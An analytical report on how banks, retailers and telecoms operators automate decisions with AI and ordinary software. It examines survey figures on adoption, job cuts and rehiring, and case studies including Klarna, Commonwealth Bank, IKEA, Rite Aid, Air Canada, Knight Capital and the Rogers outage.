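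The European Banking Authority (EBA) writes rules for banks across the European Union and monitors their use of AI. For general-purpose models and agents, the European Banking Authority (2025) listed uses such as digital assistants for customers, drafting documents, writing code and summarising. Banks have gone further with identity checks and fraud detection, where Alain Otaegui, a digital finance expert at the EBA, described a "pretty high degree of automation" in *Bank CEOs' AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs*, a May 2026 Bloomberg report in The Business Times. The EBA wants people to keep checking such processes.

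Surveys by financial regulators leave out retailers and telecoms operators, and surveys of the whole economy tend to measure AI use rather than whether people or AI make the decisions. The ECB found that 70% of euro area firms used AI but only 7% used it intensively, according to PYMNTS's *Only 7% of EU Companies Considered 'Intensive' AI Users* (2026). The UK government designed its *AI adoption survey 2026* (2026) to measure how deeply businesses have adopted AI, what holds them back and what effects they report.

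Figures on how many retailers use AI can't show how much each has automated. A supermarket whose buyers write emails with a chatbot and one whose software sets every price both count as AI users. Figures for finance are probably a poor guide to retail, because a retailer doesn't have to justify a discount to a regulator in the way a bank may have to justify refusing a loan.

### What executives expect

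Executives expect much more automation than regulators have found so far. FT Longitude, a research firm in the Financial Times group, surveyed 300 banking leaders in 31 countries with the software companies SAS and Microsoft. *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 76% of the leaders expect autonomous risk and credit decisions at scale by 2031. All but one of the 300 banks already used AI in credit and risk decisions, and 41% reported using agents.

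The 76% is compatible with the 9% ceiling in the UK survey because the UK firms were describing agents one year ahead, while the banking leaders were looking about five years ahead and could include any kind of AI. Some of what the banking leaders expect was already happening in 2013, when the car lender in *Rise of the Machines* was letting a predictive model approve loans alone.

The survey's figures may be right, but its sponsors, unlike the UK regulators, have products to sell. SAS sells software for managing risk, and Microsoft sells AI. Both companies benefit if banks believe that autonomous decisions are coming and that their own controls aren't ready. The survey supports both beliefs. Only 18% of the banks had fully working governance processes, and 42% had no defined "kill switch" for turning off a model that crosses set limits.

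The consultancy PwC surveyed more than 1,000 senior executives at US financial firms. Almost eight in ten expected their workforce to shrink by at least 20% within five years, but only 42% had modelled across the whole company how AI would change the labour they need, according to Cyprus Mail's *Financial firms face AI workforce gap as job cuts loom* (2026). So at least a third of the executives expected a cut this large at a firm that hadn't done this modelling.

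In the same survey, 77% said most of their AI investments produced no measurable return. Some of those investments may still have saved money, because a firm can't measure a saving if it never recorded what the task used to cost. PwC, which sells this kind of advice, recommends that firms set benchmarks before they invest.

### Plans to cut jobs

The large banks' announcements are mostly plans. In May 2026 Standard Chartered said it would eliminate more than 15% of its corporate function roles by 2030 as it adopts AI. Its chief executive, Bill Winters, said the change would replace some "lower-value human capital", and later tried to reassure staff who were angry about the phrase.

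A bank can meet such a target without dismissing anyone. If 4% of these employees left each year and Standard Chartered replaced none of them, the workforce would be 15% smaller after four years.

The Business Times reported that HSBC was considering cutting around 20,000 jobs, on the assumption that AI would let it shrink its middle and back offices. The cuts were still under study, so the figure is not a count of jobs lost to AI. HSBC's chief executive, Georges Elhedery, said generative AI would "destroy" certain jobs and create others.

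Nordea, a Nordic bank, says it plans to cut up to 1,500 jobs as it gives more tasks to AI. Dorrit Brandt, who chairs the Danish finance workers' union, said she saw no correlation between that number and what AI can do. The union has an interest in resisting the cuts, but the bank has the information that would settle the question, such as which tasks its software has taken over and how many hours they used to take.

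The Associated Press reported that Barclays and the US supermarket chain Kroger were among the companies that announced AI-related job cuts in 2026. It uses "AI-related" both for jobs that companies consider redundant and for jobs that they cut to free up money for AI. A supermarket that closes a regional office to pay for new software has cut staff because of AI, but it hasn't automated their work.

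### Was it AI?

Executives have reason to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, because investors may prefer hearing that a company is becoming more efficient to hearing that its sales are weak. NJBIA's *Survey finds 6 in 10 companies make AI the scapegoat for layoffs* reports a poll on this practice by Resume.org, a careers website. The poll is weak evidence, but other surveys are consistent with it.

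One survey comes from Orgvue, which sells workforce planning software. It surveyed 300 US human resources managers in September 2025 and published the results in *New research exposes the complexity of deploying AI systems in the workforce* (2026). Economic conditions were the main reason for redundancies at 43% of organisations, and company restructuring was the main reason at another 31%. Sixty-nine percent of the managers said that AI was being used to justify a broader range of changes.

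S&P Global found that 64% of enterprises bought AI to make processes more efficient, while 24% had reducing staff as an objective. Its survey of purchasing managers found a small negative effect on employment. Over the past year, the share of businesses that cut staff because of AI was 5 percentage points higher than the share that added staff. Each business counts equally in this figure, so a shop that cuts one clerk cancels out a bank that hires 500 engineers.

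J.P. Gownder, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, doubts that AI is replacing workers on a large scale. If it were, he argues, fewer people would be producing more, and national productivity figures would show a boom that hasn't appeared. This is a good argument against claims about the whole economy, but a much weaker one against a claim about one bank's back office, which is too small to affect national figures.

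To measure how many job cuts AI caused, a researcher has to estimate how many people the firm would have employed without it. A bank might cut a department from 1,000 people to 900 and attribute the change to AI. If the department would have shrunk to 950 anyway, because customers were writing fewer cheques, AI accounts for 50 of the 100 jobs. The bank's announcement would give only the 100. A researcher could estimate the 950 from similar departments that had not yet received the software, but a survey of executives includes no such comparison.

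### Regret over redundancies

The best-known figure on regret comes from an earlier Orgvue survey of 1,163 senior leaders at medium and large organisations, conducted in early 2025. The title of its press release, *55% of businesses admit wrong decisions in making employees redundant* (2025), is misleading because the 55% refers only to the 39% of leaders who had made employees redundant as a result of deploying AI. The leaders who admitted wrong decisions about these redundancies were therefore about 21% of those surveyed, or roughly 250 people.

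The wording also doesn't specify what went wrong. A leader who dismissed the wrong people, or dismissed them too early, would have made a wrong decision about redundancies even if the software worked perfectly. News reports have simplified the finding. International Business Times UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire as 32% of Bosses Rehire Roles* says the 55% admitted that the decision to cut was a mistake.

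*Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026) says Forrester has also reported that 55% of employers regret laying off workers for AI, but gives no sample for this figure. It matches Orgvue's figure and may be the same finding repeated, so it is not safe to treat it as independent confirmation.

### Who rehired, and out of how many

Surveys of rehiring have a similar problem with denominators. Robert Half, a staffing firm, surveyed about 2,000 US hiring managers. International Business Times UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* reports that 32% said their organisation had cut a role or let someone go primarily because of productivity gains from AI or automation, then rehired for that exact role. On this wording, the 32% is a share of all the managers surveyed, or about 640 people. The outlet's other article, however, opens by describing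 it as a share of only the managers who had cut a job because of AI.

The 32% could be a share of all employers or only of those that cut jobs because of AI. If 39% of employers made such cuts, as in Orgvue's survey, the first reading means that 82% of those employers reversed at least one cut, while the second means that only about 12% of all employers did. Robert Half's *The AI hiring paradox* supports the first reading, because it states that "3 in 10 employers" eliminated positions after implementing AI and later added them back.

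In the same survey, finance had the highest share of any group, at 44%. This figure probably covers finance jobs across industries rather than banks. The groups listed with it are human resources and technology, which are kinds of job, and Robert Half's Canadian survey had a category for "finance and accounting". If the US survey used the same categories, the 44% would include an accountant at a supermarket but might exclude a bank's call-centre worker.

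The Canadian survey covered 1,365 hiring managers. HRD's *How can employers gain trust of workers rehired after AI layoffs?* reports that 34% of employers who cut jobs during early AI adoption had reinstated them or created very similar ones. Tilo's (2026) *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI driven cuts* describes a poll with a much higher figure. That poll was by Careerminds, which helps firms manage layoffs, and it covered only human resources professionals who had made layoffs in the past year.

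| Survey | Who answered | Result | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Half in the US, via International Business Times UK | About 2,000 hiring managers | 32% cut a role because of AI or automation and refilled it | Probably all managers surveyed |
| Robert Half in Canada, via HRD | 1,365 hiring managers | 34% reinstated the jobs or similar ones | Employers that cut jobs in early AI adoption |
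| Orgvue, September 2025 | 300 US human resources managers | 32% had to rehire | Organisations that cut jobs because of AI's promised savings |
| Careerminds, via Tilo | 600 human resources professionals | 68% refilled at least a quarter of the roles | Organisations with AI-led layoffs |

Orgvue's 32% is a share of organisations that had cut jobs, and Robert Half's US figure probably isn't, so the match between them is a coincidence. If 39% of the 300 managers worked at organisations that had made such cuts, Orgvue's figure is based on about 117 answers and has a margin of error of more than 8 percentage points in each direction. All three companies sell services to employers that are cutting or hiring staff, so they benefit if employers believe that job cuts need more care.

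### Why one rehire isn't a failure rate

In Robert Half's US survey, a manager can truthfully report a reversal after a single rehire, so a bank that cut 50 jobs and refilled one would count as having reversed, even though 49 of the jobs were still gone.

Large firms are especially likely to report a reversal because they tend to cut more jobs. If each eliminated job has a 2% chance of being refilled, independently of the others, a firm that cut five jobs has a 10% chance of refilling at least one (1 − 0.98^5), while a firm that cut 50 has a 64% chance (1 − 0.98^50). A survey of large firms could therefore find that most had reversed at least one AI job cut even if 98% of the cuts were permanent.

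Firms also rehire for reasons unrelated to the software's performance, such as higher demand. A lender that dismissed ten debt collectors might rehire all ten if missed payments doubled, even if its AI callers were collecting as much per borrower as planned. In the Canadian survey, 38% of those who gave reasons said demand had increased, and the same share said AI had needed more human oversight and quality control than they expected, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course*.

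Forecasts also differ in whether they count companies or layoffs. The research firm Gartner expects that by 2027 half of the companies that blamed job cuts on AI will rehire people for similar work, often under new job titles. Forrester expects half of the layoffs attributed to AI to be quietly reversed. If ten companies cut 100 jobs each and five of them rehire one person each, Gartner's forecast would be met with five jobs restored, whereas Forrester's would require 500.

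Forrester also expects the jobs to return offshore or at much lower pay. If a UK bank replaces 100 call-centre workers with a chatbot, then hires 100 people abroad at half the wage, it has people in those jobs again but pays half as much in wages as it did originally, which may be a success for the bank.

Even an accurate count of rehired workers wouldn't measure how many automated decisions a firm had handed back to people. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, started recruiting customer-service staff again in 2025 but kept its AI for routine enquiries. Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed 45 redundancies the same year. Surveys of rehiring also miss failures at firms that never rehire anyone. These firms may keep a system that makes costly mistakes because customers bear the cost or because nobody at the firm has noticed.

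## Company cases in customer service and shops

Case accounts can follow one firm from the launch of its software to the point where it changed its plans, which a survey counting the firms that rehired people after an AI job cut can't do. Most of these accounts come from someone with an interest in the outcome, such as the company, its supplier or a union, so it matters who provided each fact.

### Klarna's assistant

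Klarna, which lets shoppers pay in instalments, launched a customer-service assistant in 23 markets in early 2024 that runs on an OpenAI language model. OpenAI says the assistant can manage refunds and returns, which would make it an AI agent if it can issue a refund itself. Direct Selling News reported that customers could still choose to talk to a person, so Klarna's staff took over cases when customers asked, rather than checking the assistant's responses beforehand.

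Klarna (2024) claimed that in its first month the assistant held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of the company's customer-service chats, and did the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna also reported that customers were as satisfied as with human agents, that repeat enquiries fell by 25%, and that problems took under two minutes to resolve on average, down from 11. It expected the assistant to improve its 2024 profit by $40 million.

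The 700 figure is an estimate of workload, not a count of people who lost their jobs. TechRadar notes that it is unrelated to the 700 or so employees Klarna laid off in 2022. It is also hard to reconcile with Klarna's other figures. At 11 minutes each, 2.3 million conversations would take about 422,000 hours, a month's work for more than 2,600 full-time agents. The figures are consistent if each agent handled nearly four chats at once, or if the 11 minutes included time customers spent waiting. In either case, the drop from 11 minutes to two greatly overstates the labour Klarna saved per chat.

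Klarna had stopped hiring around late 2023, shortly before the launch. Fortune (2024) reported in December that Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, had used an AI-generated version of himself to present the company's results, to prove that AI could ultimately replace all jobs. Perspective AI's *Klarna AI Customer Service*, a blog post from a software vendor, reports that Klarna's workforce had fallen by about 1,500 people, from about 5,000, by mid-2024, mostly because the company didn't replace people who left. According to the same post, Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg in May 2025 that Klarna had cut too deeply and was hiring again for premium support.

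The new jobs at Klarna were different from the old ones. *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*, by the investment research firm Sacra, describes a plan for people to provide "VIP" service while AI answers the easy questions. Klarna aimed to recruit some of these agents from its own customers and let them log in when demand was high.

Six months later, Siemiatkowski made larger claims for the assistant. He said it was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million, according to GPA's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025). These appear to be the latest public figures for the assistant. He also said Klarna did not "believe that hiring is the right approach at this point in time", according to Observer's *Klarna’s First Public Earnings Report* (2025).

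Klarna therefore reversed its hiring policy in one part of customer service, but it would be misleading to say that it reversed its use of AI. The assistant's workload rose by 22%, by Klarna's own estimate, when it should have fallen if the company had handed decisions back to people on a large scale. Klarna seems to have decided that some customers should be able to reach a person more easily, and that it had too few people to make this possible.

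Klarna is the only source for the figures of 853 agents and $60 million, and it published both two months after listing its shares in New York, when it had reason to look efficient. Observer's report doesn't give the period that the $60 million covers. Over one year it would come to about $70,000 per agent, but over the 22 months since the launch, only about $38,000 per agent a year. Later accounts don't settle the matter. Klarna (2026) reported that its transaction costs grew by 3% in the third quarter of 2026 while the value of goods sold through it grew by 10%, but those costs are for processing, credit and funding, not customer service.

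It is unclear how much service suffered before Klarna resumed hiring. The analyst Kate Leggett said the company had "overpivoted" to AI. Klarna's claim of equal customer satisfaction dates from the first month, and such an average can hide a group of unhappy customers, as it did at Alibaba.

### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

In 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia introduced an AI voice bot to sort incoming calls before they reached staff. Employees still helped callers the bot couldn't. That July the bank told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 roles, 45 of them because of the bot, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*.

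The bank based its case for the 45 cuts on a drop of about 2,000 calls a week. People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles* reports that the bot had achieved this drop, whereas The Market Online's *‘Not redundant’: CBA walks back AI-led job cuts after workload misfire* (2025) reports that the bank expected it. The bank would have had much better grounds for cutting jobs if it had measured the drop rather than only forecast it.

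Even a measured drop of 2,000 calls a week looks too small to justify 45 redundancies. At ten minutes a call, it would free about 333 hours a week, the work of about nine people on a 38-hour week. Calls would have to take an average of 51 minutes of paid time each to account for 45 full-time jobs. The bank may have expected other savings, for instance if triage also shortened the calls that still reached staff.

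By contrast, the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* reports that calls were increasing, and that managers were offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones. The union also accuses the bank of refusing to be open about call volumes. It took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

On 21 August 2025 the bank confirmed that it would keep the roles. It said its initial assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" (Crozier, 2025, *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*). The union said, more specifically, that management had not properly considered that a rise in calls would continue for several months. The bank's chief executive, Matt Comyn, said the bank had apologised to the staff (*CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work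 challenge*, 2025). They could stay, move to another job or leave with a payment.

The bank and the union still disagree about whether the bot reduced calls, but both could be right. Suppose staff were taking 50,000 calls a week, then the bot removes 2,000 while customers make 3,000 more for an unrelated reason. Staff now take 51,000 calls, so the union would be right that its members are busier, even though the bot did remove 2,000 calls, as the bank claims. The bank should base its staffing on the 51,000.

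The case is weaker evidence against voice bots than it first appears. The bank admitted a mistake in planning its staffing, not a fault in the software, and Crozier still described the bot as triaging calls on the day the bank backed down. The case is unusually good evidence of how such a mistake can happen, because the employer and its opponents agree that there was one.

### IKEA's chatbot and its design advisers

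Ingka Group, which runs most of the world's IKEA shops, launched a chatbot called Billie in 2021, before the current generation of language-model assistants. Billie handled routine enquiries, and call-centre staff handled the rest.

Ingka Group reports that from 2021 to 2023 Billie resolved about 47% of the enquiries it received, or 3.2 million interactions, and saved nearly €13 million, about €4 for each one resolved. By these figures, Billie received about 6.8 million enquiries and failed to resolve about 3.6 million of them.

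Over the same period Ingka retrained 8,500 call-centre workers. Reuters' *IKEA bets on remote interior design as AI changes sales strategy* (2023) describes them as trained to be interior design advisers, but Ingka's own list of new skills also includes online sales and difficult customer enquiries, so some of the 8,500 may still be doing customer service. In 2023 British customers paid £25 for a video call of 45 to 60 minutes with a design adviser, or £125 for three workspace consultations with a floorplan.

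In June 2023 a journalist asked Ulrika Biesèrt, who was responsible for Ingka's workforce, whether more AI would mean fewer employees. "That's not what we're seeing right now," she answered, according to RTÉ. CX Today, citing Fortune, has since reported that Billie can assist 74% of customers and that annual revenue from Ingka's remote-sales centres has risen from €1.08 billion to €1.25 billion.

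The extra €170 million of sales can't be compared directly with the €13 million that Ingka saved through the chatbot, because sales aren't profit and some of these customers would have bought the same kitchen in a shop. If a tenth of the increase were additional profit, that would be €17 million a year, from which Ingka would have to subtract the cost of retraining 8,500 people. Nobody outside the company has shown how much of the growth came from the retrained staff.

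Ingka had an advantage over Commonwealth Bank because it could offer its staff other work. It started retraining them in the year it launched Billie, and customers were willing to pay for what they learned to do. A bank's call centre has no obvious equivalent of the £25 consultation. Ingka also ran less risk if Billie resolved fewer enquiries than the company hoped, since it still employed people who knew how to answer them.

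Nearly all of this information comes from Ingka. It is unclear whether "resolved" means that the customer's problem was solved or only that the customer stopped asking. If Ingka counted people who gave up, the 47% is a containment rate, which is the share of enquiries that never reached a human agent.

### Rite Aid's face matching

Rite Aid, an American drugstore chain, used software to recognise suspects but left employees to confront them. According to the complaint by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, as summarised in Manatt's *FTC Bans Rite Aid From Using AI Facial Recognition*, the chain used facial recognition in hundreds of shops from at least October 2012 to July 2020. The software, a predictive model, compared customers' faces with a watchlist of people Rite Aid suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. When it found a match, it alerted employees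 by email or phone, and the company had instructed them to act on these alerts.

Rite Aid used facial recognition to keep "persons of interest" out of its shops. This was formally prior review, because an employee saw each alert before a customer faced any consequence. According to the FTC, the system produced thousands of false matches. Zahn (2023) reports in *Rite Aid banned from use of facial recognition in stores* that employees acted on these matches, and that the false accusations fell disproportionately on people of colour.

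False matches are likely in any system of this kind because so few shoppers are on the list. Suppose one customer in 10,000 is on it, and the software flags 90% of those people and only 0.1% of everyone else. Among 100,000 customers, it would correctly flag nine and wrongly flag about 100. Employees would need to know that more than nine in ten alerts are wrong to treat an alert as a reason to look again, rather than assume the shopper is a thief.

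The FTC alleges that Rite Aid did little to tell employees that its facial recognition system could produce false matches. According to the FTC's guidance on the case, training concentrated on how to use the system's website and add people to the watchlist, and either omitted false matches or covered them briefly. The watchlist photographs made errors more likely. Chain Store Age reports that many came from security cameras, employees' phones and news stories, and that the company broke its own rules by using blurred and badly lit ones.

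Some of the facial recognition system's errors should have been obvious. Fox Business' *FTC bans Rite Aid's use of AI facial recognition* reports that the system sometimes matched a customer with someone whom staff had added to the watchlist thousands of miles away, or flagged the same person at dozens of different shops. An employee in one shop would see only one of those alerts. Head office could have seen them all, but the FTC alleges that Rite Aid had no procedure for tracking false matches or how employees responded to them. The company later adopted software with a button for reporting a "bad match" and required staff to use it, but didn't check that they did. Rite Aid therefore couldn't have known how often the system was wrong, even though shop employees were reviewing its matches.

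In December 2023 Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition, which it had not used in its shops since 2020. Because the company settled, no court tested the FTC's detailed allegations at trial. The FTC alleged thousands of false matches over nearly eight years in hundreds of shops but gave no error rate, so these could be most of the alerts or a small share of them.

### Chatbots at British telecoms operators

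The closest telecoms equivalent to the Rite Aid case is a review of the whole British market by the regulator, Ofcom, which published its initial assessment in September 2026. There is no comparable public investigation of a single operator's customer-service AI.

Telecoms operators differ in how much they have automated. According to Choose's *Ofcom examines how AI could change the telecoms customer experience*, the mobile network EE says its virtual assistant handles tens of thousands of conversations a week, while Virgin Media O2 uses its Lumi AI tool to help human agents and summarise calls. Virgin Media O2 has linked its tools to a fall in complaints. Comms Council UK, a trade body, told Ofcom that its members more often use AI behind the scenes and keep people involved in key decisions. Ofcom also found that operators generally restrict what their AI can do.

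Ofcom's *Consumers using AI to help manage their telecoms services* finds limited evidence of AI causing systemic harm to telecoms customers. One reason may be that few of them use it. Only 8% of British adults online use an AI tool for anything to do with their telecoms services, and 6% use one to resolve a problem. Those figures may include people who ask a general chatbot about their router.

Complaints may also not show that AI contributed to a problem. Comms Council UK reports few complaints explicitly about AI tools. But a customer who spends an hour trying and failing to get past a chatbot over a wrong £40 charge will probably complain about the charge. One participant in Ofcom's research described answering a series of questions and ending up back at the start, much like the customers in the CFPB's review of bank chatbots. Ofcom has warned operators that it would be concerned if their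 AI became a "gatekeeper" between customers and the support operators must provide. The consumer group Which? wants chatbots to tell customers clearly how to reach a person.

Australian complaint figures have the same limitation. *Telco complaints data highlights wait times and escalations* (2026), from ACMA, the communications regulator, puts the average time to resolve a complaint at 5.9 days in the last quarter of 2025, up from 5.7 the quarter before. AAP reported that the share of complaints going to the ombudsman rose from 6.9% to 7.1%. It also reported a warning from Professor Jeannie Peterson that chatbots take too long to admit they don't know an answer. She may well be right, but these figures cover complaints of every kind and the changes are small, so they can't show whether chatbots caused delays.

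### Who answers for a chatbot

Air Canada's chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. According to another page on the airline's website, customers couldn't claim after travelling. When Moffatt took the airline to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, the airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had said.

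In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission". Rivers (2024) held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there. He also saw no reason why customers should check one part of the website against another. Air Canada never explained what kind of chatbot it was, and the ruling didn't depend on it. On this reasoning, a firm is as responsible for what a language model makes up as for what its staff write.

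The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chat and exchanged emails with the airline for months before going to the tribunal. A ruling like this makes the firm bear more of the harm from its mistakes, but only when customers pursue claims. If one in 20 misled customers won a claim of this size, each wrong answer would cost the airline about C$41 on average and the customer C$651 before compensation.

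### How failures become public

Each of these failures reached the public because somebody could expose it. Commonwealth Bank's staff could see the queue of calls, and their union could take the bank to a tribunal. Rite Aid faced a federal agency that had placed it under a data security order in 2010, and Moffatt had the screenshot. When a customer believes a chatbot's wrong answer and never learns it was wrong, there is no case to study.

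Complaints can badly understate a problem even when people notice it. Australia's telecoms ombudsman investigated an operator that had failed to give customers the credits it promised in a promotion. The ombudsman had received fewer than 100 complaints about a fault that affected more than 10,000 people, according to Ozspeedtest's *Telco complaints figures are not always good indicator of seriousness of issues*. Complaints can also overstate a firm's mistakes. The Canadian Telecommunications Association, which represents operators, told Cartt.ca that the national complaints body's acceptance of a complaint is not a finding that the operator did anything wrong.

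Successes are reported selectively too, because companies such as Klarna and Ingka choose which results to announce. Suppose 1,000 firms automate their customer service and 50 of them, or 5%, fail badly. If ten of the failures make the news and 19 of the successful firms publish their results, about a third of the published cases will be failures. If 190 successful firms published instead, the share would match the true rate of 5%, but a reader would have no way to know that.

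The cases are much better evidence of where to look for faults. Commonwealth Bank wrongly forecast how many calls people would make, and Rite Aid's alleged errors included poor photographs, inadequate training and a failure to check that staff reported bad matches. Air Canada had published two versions of the same policy. A test of the software alone, such as the tau tests with their simulated customers, could have missed all of these faults because they arose in the firms' planning, data and training.

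## Investigations of trading losses, pricing errors and network outages

Most well-documented failures of automated decisions involve ordinary automation rather than AI. They show how one fault can affect many decisions when nobody reviews them individually, but not how often AI makes mistakes. Regulators tend to investigate only large failures, so the record leaves out faults that did little harm.

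Official investigations are more detailed than most company accounts. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, have each published a timeline of a failure, precise to the minute.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. Its rule-based software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market without a person approving them. On 1 August 2012 the software bought and sold shares by mistake for 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) sets out how this happened. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

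The fault began with a function called Power Peg, which Knight had used until 2003. Power Peg kept sending small orders until a counter showed that they had filled the customer's original order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software but left Power Peg on its servers without testing whether it still worked.

In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. The code reused a yes-or-no marker that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Reusing it was safe only if Knight removed Power Peg from every server. Knight began installing the new code in stages on 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and the firm had no rule requiring a second technician to do so.

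At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight sent a group of staff the first warning, an email about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". It had sent 97 of these emails by the time the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When the market opened, seven servers handled their orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, whose counter no longer worked, so it kept sending orders after it had filled the original ones. From 212 customer orders, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

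Knight's staff were supervising the system, and senior employees noticed large positions building up in one account as the market opened. The account had a limit of $2 million, but the monitoring screen didn't show it and couldn't block new orders. If the positions grew at a steady pace, they passed $2 million in less than a second.

Staff then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, so those servers started running Power Peg too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, and the software kept trading while staff looked for the cause.

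A person could easily have prevented the loss before 9:30 by checking the eighth server or reading one of the emails. After that, Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average, so even an employee who disconnected the system within a minute might not have prevented a serious loss. An automatic limit on orders could have acted faster. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but not for this software.

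Knight also had a smaller warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to generate live price quotes, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the controls on that system but did not look broadly at whether its other systems could send faulty orders.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access, according to the SEC (2013). It also agreed to hire an independent consultant to review how it installed software, limited orders and responded to incidents.

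### Prices of one penny and $23 million

Sellers on Amazon's marketplace often use rule-based repricing software, which changes their prices when a competitor's price changes. On the evening of 12 December 2014, a fault in one such service, RepricerExpress, listed thousands of products on Amazon's UK site at £0.01 for about an hour. The Guardian reported at the time that many of the sellers were small businesses, some of which feared losing tens of thousands of pounds.

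A shop that had paid £15 each for 1,000 items and sold them for a penny each would have lost £14,990. A separate program that rejected any price below cost would have prevented this loss without having to detect the fault in the repricing software. A person could also have taken the products off sale, but a small shop is unlikely to have anyone watching its prices on a Friday evening.

Amazon said it had cancelled the vast majority of the orders immediately. It could do so because there is normally a delay between an order and its dispatch, as Perrow recommends in his theory of tightly coupled systems. Cancelling did not help where a warehouse had already sent the goods.

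Prices can also go wrong when every program works as intended. In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen described in a blog post how two booksellers were pricing new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, a textbook on developmental biology. About once a day, each seller's software set its price as a fixed multiple of the other's:

first seller's price = 0.9983 × second seller's price

second seller's price = 1.270589 × first seller's price

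Each round therefore multiplied the first seller's price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. If the first seller started at $100, the second would ask $127.06. The first would then move to $126.84 and the second to $161.17. After 51 rounds, the two prices would be about $18.5 million and $23.5 million. The second seller's actual price peaked at $23,698,655.93.

Eisen guessed that the first seller wanted to be slightly cheaper than its only rival. The second may have had no copy and planned to buy the first seller's if a customer ordered one. Both rules make sense against a competitor who sets normal prices. Together they drove prices up because each seller set its price as a multiple of the other's, and the product of the two multiples was greater than one. If both sellers had undercut each other, the product would have been below one and prices would have fallen towards zero.

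Testing either seller's software on its own could have failed to reveal this. A person had weeks to notice, and anyone who saw the listing would have known the price was absurd. The first seller's price eventually dropped to $106.23, presumably because somebody looked. There is no record of anyone buying the book at the inflated prices, so the sellers probably lost only the chance to sell it at a normal price.

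### The low-risk change that shut down Rogers

On 8 July 2022 more than 12 million customers of Rogers, a Canadian telecoms operator, lost mobile, home phone or internet service, most of them for nearly a day. Canada's telecoms regulator, the CRTC, published an independent review by Xona Partners, *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024). The review is based mainly on information from Rogers, and the public version omits many technical details.

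Rogers was in the sixth of seven phases of upgrading its core network, which carried both mobile and fixed-line traffic. At 4:43 a.m., staff deleted a filter while tidying the settings of some routers. The filter had limited how much routing information these routers passed to the core routers. Without it, the core routers received more than they could process. They began failing within two minutes, and by 4:58 services were down across Canada.

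Human error triggered the Rogers outage, but an algorithm had reduced the chance that anyone would catch the mistake. Xona Partners found that Rogers initially assessed the risk of the upgrade as "High". Because earlier changes had succeeded, the algorithm lowered the rating to "Medium" and then to "Low" for the change that caused the outage. Staff therefore didn't have to get approval from more senior colleagues or test the change in a laboratory. Xona concluded that the "Low" rating went against industry norms, which call for close scrutiny of such changes.

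The algorithm lowered the rating on very little evidence. If each phase had a 10% chance of causing an outage, five phases would still pass without one 59% of the time (0.9^5). Even if all the phases had been identical, five successes would have been statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%. The sixth phase also changed something different, so the earlier successes were even weaker evidence of its risk.

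The algorithm's mistake removed the extra review. A refund system that assigns high confidence to wrong decisions has the same weakness. A high risk rating wouldn't have guaranteed a better result, because the settings audits in Rogers' change management process failed to flag the deletion.

Nobody could realistically have diagnosed and reversed the fault in the two minutes before the routers began to fail. Rogers took about 14 hours to identify the cause. Engineers normally reached the routers through a management network that depended on the core network, so they lost access when the core network failed. Many also relied on Rogers phones, so they couldn't contact each other. Almost five hours into the outage, the company was sending out SIM cards from other operators.

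Rogers had made several changes to the network that night, and its engineers first focused on the wrong one. Reversing the latest change is easy only if staff know which change caused the problem. Knight's staff made a similar mistake when they removed the working code.

A large proportion of Rogers customers couldn't reach the 9-1-1 emergency service. This was partly because Rogers' radio masts were still running, so many phones stayed connected to them instead of switching to another operator's network. Rogers first told customers about the outage more than four hours after the deletion, and its messages didn't explain how to reach 9-1-1.

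Rogers has since limited how much routing information its core routers accept. This limit would have prevented the outage even with the same human mistake and risk rating. Rogers also built a separate management network and replaced the risk algorithm. The new algorithm would have rated the change as high risk, but the reviewers warned that it is complex and can be judged only once it is in use.

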